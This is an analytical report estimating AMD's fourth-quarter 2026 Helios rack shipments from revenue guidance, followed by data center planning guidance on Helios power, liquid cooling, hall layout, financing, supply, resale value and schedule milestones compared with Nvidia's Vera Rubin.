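AMD forecast revenue of about $17 billion for the fourth quarter, plus or minus 3%, according to Reuters. In the third quarter it earned $13.38 billion, of which $8.55 billion came from data centers. That leaves $4.83 billion for PC chips, game consoles and everything else. If those other businesses earn the same again, data center revenue has to rise by $3.62 billion:

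$17 billion − $4.83 billion = $12.17 billion

$12.17 billion − $8.55 billion = $3.62 billion

Helios will account for part of this increase, and server CPUs and other products for the rest. AMD doesn't publish the split, so the table shows three cases. The middle case assumes that two thirds of the increase comes from Helios and that each rack sells for $5.25 million, the midpoint of the $5 million to $5.5 million range that Mujtaba reported.

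| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's total revenue | $16.49 billion | $17 billion | $17.51 billion |
| Revenue outside data centers | $4.83 billion | $4.83 billion | $4.35 billion |
| Increase in data center revenue | $3.11 billion | $3.62 billion | $4.61 billion |
| Part that comes from Helios | one third | two thirds | all, plus $1 billion that replaces older GPUs |
| Helios revenue | $1.0 billion | $2.4 billion | $5.6 billion |
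| AMD's revenue per rack | $5.5 million | $5.25 million | $4.1 million |
| Helios racks | 190 | 460 | 1,370 |
| GPUs | 14,000 | 33,000 | 99,000 |

The low case allows for a strong quarter in server CPUs. That is quite possible, because Su said early demand for Venice was the strongest for any new EPYC generation, and cloud companies were starting to deploy it that quarter. In the high case, revenue outside data centers falls by 10% as PC sales slow, and customers buy Helios instead of $1 billion of older GPUs. The high case also assumes that AMD earns only $4.1 million per rack because other companies supply some of the parts. AMD's forecast for the OpenAI deal implies that figure.

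The highest result is seven times the lowest, so the estimate shows only the order of magnitude, which is hundreds of racks and possibly a little over a thousand. Several things could push the true number further up or down:

- The rack price comes from the press, and large customers probably pay less.
- The calculation treats Helios revenue in the third quarter as zero. Every $500 million that AMD earned from Helios then, and earns again in the fourth quarter, would add about 100 racks.
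- AMD may book revenue when it sells GPUs to a server maker, before anyone has assembled the rack. Some of these "racks" could still be parts in a warehouse at the end of December.
- Meta's half-size GPU sells for much less. Reuters puts the Meta deal at up to $60 billion for chips, or $10 billion per gigawatt, compared with about $21 billion for standard Helios hardware. If Meta takes many of the early systems, the same revenue would represent more racks.

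AMD's forecast that its adjusted gross margin will slip from 56% to about 55% doesn't narrow the range. If Helios alone caused the drop, Helios's margin would have to be about 40% in the low case, 49% in the middle case and 53% in the high case. All three are believable for a new product that uses a lot of expensive memory.

Even the high estimate is small compared with the orders. The middle estimate of 460 racks would draw about 0.11 gigawatts, and at that quarterly rate, delivering OpenAI's first gigawatt would take about nine quarters. Oracle's first 50,000 GPUs would fill almost 700 racks. On the November call, an analyst put AMD's planned deployments for 2027 at roughly 3 gigawatts. If all of that were Helios, AMD and its partners would need to ship an average of 3,100 racks a quarter. The middle estimate is 15% of that rate, and the high estimate is 44%.

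The middle case of 460 racks is between a ninth and a fifth of the number of Vera Rubin racks that Nvidia seems to have sold in its first quarter of shipments. Those 460 racks hold 33,000 GPUs, so both AMD's "volume shipment" and SemiAnalysis's "low volume" could be fair descriptions. AMD's fourth-quarter results, due in early 2027, should help show which case is closest. Data center revenue well above $13 billion would point to the high case or beyond, unless server CPUs explain the excess.

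## Planning a 2026–2027 data center around Helios

A Helios rack needs a space 1.2 meters wide, up to 246 kilowatts of electricity and liquid cooling. A site with a 1-gigawatt grid connection can run about 3,400 of them. A hall designed for one company's racks needs some rebuilding to fit the other's, so a buyer has to choose early or pay for a hall that can take both. Vera Rubin is the safer choice for most capacity needed before mid-2027, and Helios becomes a stronger option later that year.

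### The cabinet, its power and its cooling

AMD's *Most Powerful Rack-scale AI Infrastructure* calls Helios "a reference design, not a product for sale", so a planner can start from the published figures but should replace them with the manufacturer's drawings before ordering pipes or cables.

The cabinet's format, Open Rack Wide, first appeared in Meta's *Open Hardware Is the Future of AI Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The Open Compute Project's *Delivering an Open Data Center Ecosystem for AI* (2026) lists the specification among its newly approved designs in April 2026. According to ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios Architecture Deep Dive*, the cabinet is 120 centimeters wide, twice the width of the earlier Open Rack. It holds 44 units of equipment, a height of about 2.1 meters.

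AMD's brief for Helios doesn't list the rack's weight. HPE lists a loaded Nvidia NVL72 rack at about 3,300 pounds (1,500 kg), or about 2,300 kg per square meter of floor it covers. A double-wide rack like Helios would weigh about 3,000 kg at the same load per square meter. AMD says the double-wide layout reduces weight density, but a structural engineer needs the manufacturer's weight figure to check the floor and the route from the loading dock.

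AMD developed a building plan for Helios with Schneider Electric, a French maker of power and cooling equipment. The plan's maximum is 246 kilowatts per rack, according to Schneider's cooling subsidiary, Motivair (2026). That is roughly 20 times the power density of a conventional corporate rack, according to Fierce Network's *Schneider Electric, AMD unveil Helios AI blueprint* (2026). A vertical metal busbar distributes the power within the rack at 50 volts. At full load it carries about 4,900 amps (246,000 ÷ 50), which helps explain why AMD cools the busbar with liquid too.

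The building has to remove the same amount of energy as heat. In Schneider's plan, liquid takes away 84% of it and air takes the rest:

Liquid: 0.84 × 246 = 207 kilowatts per rack

Air: 0.16 × 246 = 39 kilowatts per rack

A data center built around Helios still needs air cooling. ServeTheHome describes virtually every part of the rack as liquid-cooled, but the 39 kilowatts left for air to remove is about three times the entire heat of a conventional rack.

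The cooling liquid runs in two loops. One brings water at 36°C to coolant distribution units, which contain pumps and heat exchangers. The other carries coolant at 40°C from these units to the racks. Each rack needs 385 liters a minute, and at that rate the coolant warms by about 8°C as it passes through. Because both loops run warm, outdoor coolers can replace chillers, which use a lot of energy, in many climates. The plan also includes battery-backed pumps and five minutes of stored cooling, because the outdoor equipment takes time to restart after a power cut.

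The owner can remove the remaining heat by fitting a radiator to the back of each rack, or by enclosing the hot aisle and blowing the air through fan walls, which are coolers at the edge of the hall. The radiators reduce the number of fan walls a 40-rack hall needs from seven to two.

Schneider Electric's *10.4 MW Greenfield / 6.2 MW Retrofit* provides drawings, equipment lists and simulations for the whole design. The layout lets technicians service any part of the power or cooling system without shutting down the hall. The design follows American electrical standards, so a buyer elsewhere would have to adapt it. A Schneider director told Fierce Network that such a blueprint could shorten a project's design by months, but that is a supplier's estimate, and the efficiency figures come from models. ABI Research, a market research firm, sensibly advises operators to ask for the engineering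 documents rather than rely on either company's marketing.

### Putting either rack in the same hall

HPE's NVL72 rack, which uses Blackwell-generation parts, is 600 millimeters wide, and a Vera Rubin rack is probably the same width. Fierce Network gives 132 kilowatts for designs built around the GB200 NVL72, Nvidia's first 72-GPU rack. For Vera Rubin, cost figures from Ibarra and colleagues imply 245 kilowatts per rack including cooling, or about 217 kilowatts for the rack itself if cooling and other overhead add 13%. The table applies these figures to a 12-meter row.

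| | Helios | Vera Rubin NVL72 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack width | 1.2 m | 0.6 m | 0.6 m |
| Power per rack | up to 246 kW | about 217 kW (estimate) | 132 kW |
| Racks in the row | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| GPUs in the row | 720 | 1,440 | 1,440 |
| Power for the row | 2.5 MW | 4.3 MW | 2.6 MW |

Switching a Vera Rubin hall to Helios halves the number of GPUs in each row and leaves more than 40% of the row's power unused. Workers also have to move the power feeds and pipe connections, and add air cooling if the hall has little.

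Switching from Helios to Vera Rubin is easier than the reverse. A row built for Helios has enough power for 11 Vera Rubin racks, or 792 GPUs, slightly more than it held with Helios. Nearly half of the floor stays empty, though, and the feeds and pipes still need changes.

An older data hall built for Nvidia's GB200 racks has almost exactly the total power Helios needs. But each rack position supplies only 132 kilowatts, so electricians have to combine two feeds for every Helios rack, and the cooling needs a similar change.

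Helios's double width matters least in ordinary data centers, which run out of power long before they run out of floor space. In Schneider's retrofit, ten Helios racks and seven support racks replace 132 older racks, while 176 others stay in service at 20 kilowatts each. If the replaced racks also drew 20 kilowatts each, they used 2.64 megawatts in total, almost the same as the new equipment. The owner gets 720 GPUs without a larger grid connection but loses 43% of the old racks.

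Large operators would like to choose their chips as late as possible. According to The Stack, the Open Compute Project has complained that conflicting requirements from customers and suppliers make this hard for data center builders. One practical answer is a hall with 1.2-meter bays that could each take one Helios or one Vera Rubin rack. Each bay would have about 250 kilowatts of power, 40 kilowatts of air cooling and pipe connections that fit both racks. The owner pays for some empty floor and extra plumbing, but can delay the choice by several months.

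Such a hall may still not suit later racks. Data Center Frontier's *AMD Helios Takes AI Infrastructure Fight to Rack Scale* notes that Nvidia's plans for racks of several hundred kilowatts are pushing the industry toward higher-voltage power distribution. The Open Compute Project is also working on direct-current supply for whole buildings. An owner who expects to replace the racks within five years should leave room for new electrical equipment.

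### From gigawatts to racks

Planners can calculate how many racks a site can power by dividing its total power by its power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of total site power to the power that reaches the computing equipment. They then subtract what the support equipment needs and divide the rest by the power of one rack.

Motivair gives a modelled PUE of 1.121 to 1.137, so 1.13 is a fair middle value. The full-size hall has 40 Helios racks, which draw 9.84 megawatts, and 22 air-cooled support racks that bring the total to 10.44. For a site with 1 gigawatt:

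1,000 MW ÷ 1.13 = 885 MW for computing equipment

885 MW × (9.84 ÷ 10.44) = 834 MW for Helios racks

834 MW ÷ 0.246 MW = 3,390 racks, with 244,000 GPUs

The answer changes with what the gigawatt measures. The earlier estimate of 4,100 racks per gigawatt was based on Vera Rubin's power use.

| One gigawatt of | Helios racks | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Helios racks only | 4,070 | 293,000 |
| all computing equipment | 3,830 | 276,000 |
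| site power, PUE 1.13 | 3,390 | 244,000 |
| site power, PUE 1.5 | 2,550 | 184,000 |

A site with a PUE of 1.5, which is close to the industry average according to Fierce Network, can power a quarter fewer racks than an efficient one. Motivair's PUE is an average over the year, but cooling uses more power on the hottest days, and the grid connection has to cover that peak.

At full power, each Helios GPU accounts for 4.1 kilowatts at the site, including its share of support racks and cooling. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $0.33 an hour. The earlier cost estimate used $0.27, on the assumption that Helios draws no more power than Vera Rubin. A buyer who expects to run the racks near their limit should add 6 cents per GPU-hour to that estimate.

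Oracle's first 50,000 GPUs work out as follows:

50,000 ÷ 72 = 694 racks, with 32 GPUs left over

694 × 0.246 MW = 171 MW for the racks

171 MW × (10.44 ÷ 9.84) × 1.13 = 205 MW at the site

They would fill a little more than 17 of Schneider's 40-rack halls.

### The order of work and where it slips

A delay at one stage holds up the ones after it, though the owner can build the hall while the manufacturer makes the racks.

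1. **Power connection.** The utility has to approve the load, and the owner has to build a substation. This often takes years, so a site without an agreed connection date is a poor candidate for 2027. Transformers and permits are common causes of delay.
2. **Cooling.** Contractors install the pipes, pumps and outdoor coolers, then flush the loops, because dirt can block the narrow channels on the chips. They should test the system at full heat with electric heaters before any rack arrives. Problems they find at this stage are much cheaper to fix.
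3. **Chips and memory.** A packaging plant can't finish an MI455X until it has all twelve HBM stacks, so a shortage of memory can leave finished compute chips waiting.
4. **Rack assembly.** The manufacturer fits the trays, tunes the retimers, which is slow work, and tests the complete rack.
5. **Installation.** The cabinet has to fit through every door and elevator on its route. Technicians then connect the network cards, two or three per GPU, which means between 5,760 and 8,640 cards in a hall of 40 racks.
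6. **Acceptance tests.** A first-time buyer should allow more than three months, since Meta needed at least that long.

A rack that arrives before the building is ready costs about $2,900 a day while it sits idle, based on $5.25 million over five years. Forty idle racks would cost $115,000 a day, and Oracle's 694 would cost $2 million a day. The contract should let the buyer delay delivery if the grid connection is late.

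### Supply, land and money for 3 gigawatts

On AMD's November 2026 earnings call, an analyst asked whether customers would have the financing and land for roughly 3 gigawatts of AMD deployments in 2027. Kovar reports that Su claimed "good visibility into 2027 land, power, shelves" and said AMD knew which data centers the GPUs were going to and had planned the increase with its customers.

Su's answer suggests that the buildings will be ready, because a customer that has given AMD a list of sites has probably started work on them. It is weaker evidence that the sites will have power on time, since a utility can miss a date that both AMD and the customer expected it to meet. The part of the answer that Kovar quotes doesn't address financing.

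Investors ask about financing because the sums are large. If the 3 gigawatts count only Helios racks, they come to about 12,200 racks, or $64 billion at the reported price. Customers would have to raise that money on top of the cost of land, buildings and substations. AMD's equity deals don't solve this, because customers get the shares only after they buy. A buyer who rents from a smaller cloud company should ask whether it has already borrowed the money for the racks it is promising.

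The same 12,200 racks would need 10.5 million HBM4 stacks if they all used the MI455X:

12,200 × 864 = 10.5 million

That many stacks could supply about 18,300 Vera Rubin racks, though the MI450X and Meta's half-size GPUs would lower AMD's total.

*AMD Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that AMD was already coping with higher component prices and tight supply in August. Eastmoney reports that supply limits were again a central topic on the November call, although AMD forecast revenue growth of more than 80% for 2027. AMD is unlikely to have forecast this much growth without promises from its suppliers, but that doesn't mean racks will be easy for a small buyer to get.

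### Choosing for late 2026, early 2027 and late 2027

By early December 2026, it was too late to order either rack for delivery that year. A company that needs capacity immediately has to rent it or take over someone else's allocation. Such a company is more likely to find Vera Rubin than Helios because Nvidia is well ahead in volume. Older Blackwell racks may be easier to find. At this point, Helios makes sense mainly as a trial for a company that plans to buy more.

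In early 2027, Vera Rubin is still the safer main choice, especially for training. Fierce Network expected Helios to ship in volume in 2027, and ABI Research puts the start of mass production in the second quarter. ABI's date conflicts with AMD's account and matches SemiAnalysis's disputed February forecast, but it is a reasonable worst case to plan for. Anthropic's first gigawatt is due to start in the first half of the year, and AMD says OpenAI's deployments will accelerate throughout 2027, so a buyer would be competing with both for supply. Helios is worth choosing if the manufacturer has GPUs reserved for the order, the buyer's own model runs well on a test rack, and the buyer can tolerate a delay of three to six months. Inference services that need a lot of memory would benefit most.

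By late 2027, Helios should have a year of fault records, more complete public software and independent test results, which would help buyers compare it with Vera Rubin. It could be the better purchase for inference if those tests confirm its cost advantage. Buyers will also have newer products to consider. AMD plans to launch the MI500 series in 2027, and Data Center Frontier expects a new Helios platform with it, followed by the MI600 generation in 2028. Nvidia will follow Vera Rubin with a rack based on its Rubin Ultra GPU.

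Waiting for AMD's next rack, Helios 500, is risky for anyone who needs working capacity in 2027. AMD has given a launch year but not a shipping date. If AMD repeats its 2026 schedule, with a launch in late July, first shipments two months later and at least three months of customer tests, production use would begin around the end of December 2027. Shan and colleagues also expect the new system to span three racks, which could require a different hall.

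A simple calculation shows how much better the next rack has to be. Suppose a company plans for a fixed period of five years and waits nine months. It then has 51 months of use instead of 60:

60 ÷ 51 = 1.18

The new rack has to do 18% more work per month for the same total cost to make up for the wait. The threshold is higher if customers would pay more for tokens now than later. New generations often improve by more than 18%, so waiting can be sensible, particularly if the site won't have power until 2028. A company that already has power and customers will usually do better to buy now and save part of its site for the next rack.

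### Resale value and the cost of two software stacks

Neither rack has a resale market yet. Helios will probably lose value faster than Vera Rubin at first, because a second owner needs wide bays and engineers who know ROCm, and far more companies already run Nvidia's software. Helios's large memory could help its resale value later, since old GPUs often end up serving models that need memory capacity more than speed.

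A small difference in resale value can noticeably change the cost of ownership. If a $5.25 million rack sells for 20% of its price after three years and an equally priced competitor sells for 30%, the gap is $525,000. Over three years of continuous use, that comes to $0.28 per GPU-hour, or about 8% of SemiAnalysis's estimated ownership cost for Vera Rubin. A buyer should compare Helios and Vera Rubin once with equal resale values and once with no resale value for Helios.

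Buying both racks protects against a delay by either company and gives the buyer leverage on price. Its main cost is the second software stack. Every new model needs tuning and accuracy tests on both systems, and the operator has to keep two sets of spare parts. Suppose this takes ten extra engineers at $500,000 a year each, for a total of $5 million:

| Helios racks | GPU-hours per year | Extra cost per GPU-hour |
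|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25 million | $0.20 |
| 694 | 438 million | $0.01 |

If Helios saved 10% of Vera Rubin's $3.57 per GPU-hour, the cost of the extra engineers would use up more than half of the saving at 40 racks and about 3% at 694. Supporting two stacks is therefore easy to justify for a company of Oracle's size, but doubtful for a buyer with a single hall unless that buyer uses only standard software. A company that buys both should keep each training run on one type of rack and serve each model on only one type, so engineers don't have to tune every model twice.

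### Public signs that Helios is on schedule

The best signs of progress on Helios are events that require working racks outside AMD's control, such as the launch of a cloud service open to any customer. AMD (2025) said that Oracle would offer the first publicly available Helios supercluster. The cloud launches Su announced for early 2027 are for ordinary servers with Venice CPUs, so they won't show progress on Helios.

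| Milestone | On schedule | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Server makers' shipments | HPE, Dell, Lenovo or Supermicro confirms deliveries made by the end of 2026 | all of them still say "coming soon" in February 2027 |
| AMD's fourth-quarter results | AMD reports a large rise in Helios revenue | CPUs account for most of the growth |
| Cloud service | any customer can rent Helios from Oracle or Azure by mid-2027 | access is still by invitation |
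| Anthropic's first gigawatt | racks start to arrive by June 2027 | no site or date by spring |
| Volume | about 3,100 racks a quarter by mid-2027 | mass production is only starting |
| Public tests | InferenceX or MLPerf results from a full rack in early 2027 | results only from a few GPUs |
| MI500 series | AMD gives a shipping date with the launch | the launch moves to 2028 |

The dates for cloud service, volume and public tests are planning thresholds that AMD has not promised to meet. A buyer who wants Helios running by late 2027 should set a final decision date before contractors finalize the pipe and power layout. If server makers have confirmed no deliveries by then and no outside customer can rent the rack, it is safer to fit out the first hall for Vera Rubin and reserve a later one for Helios.
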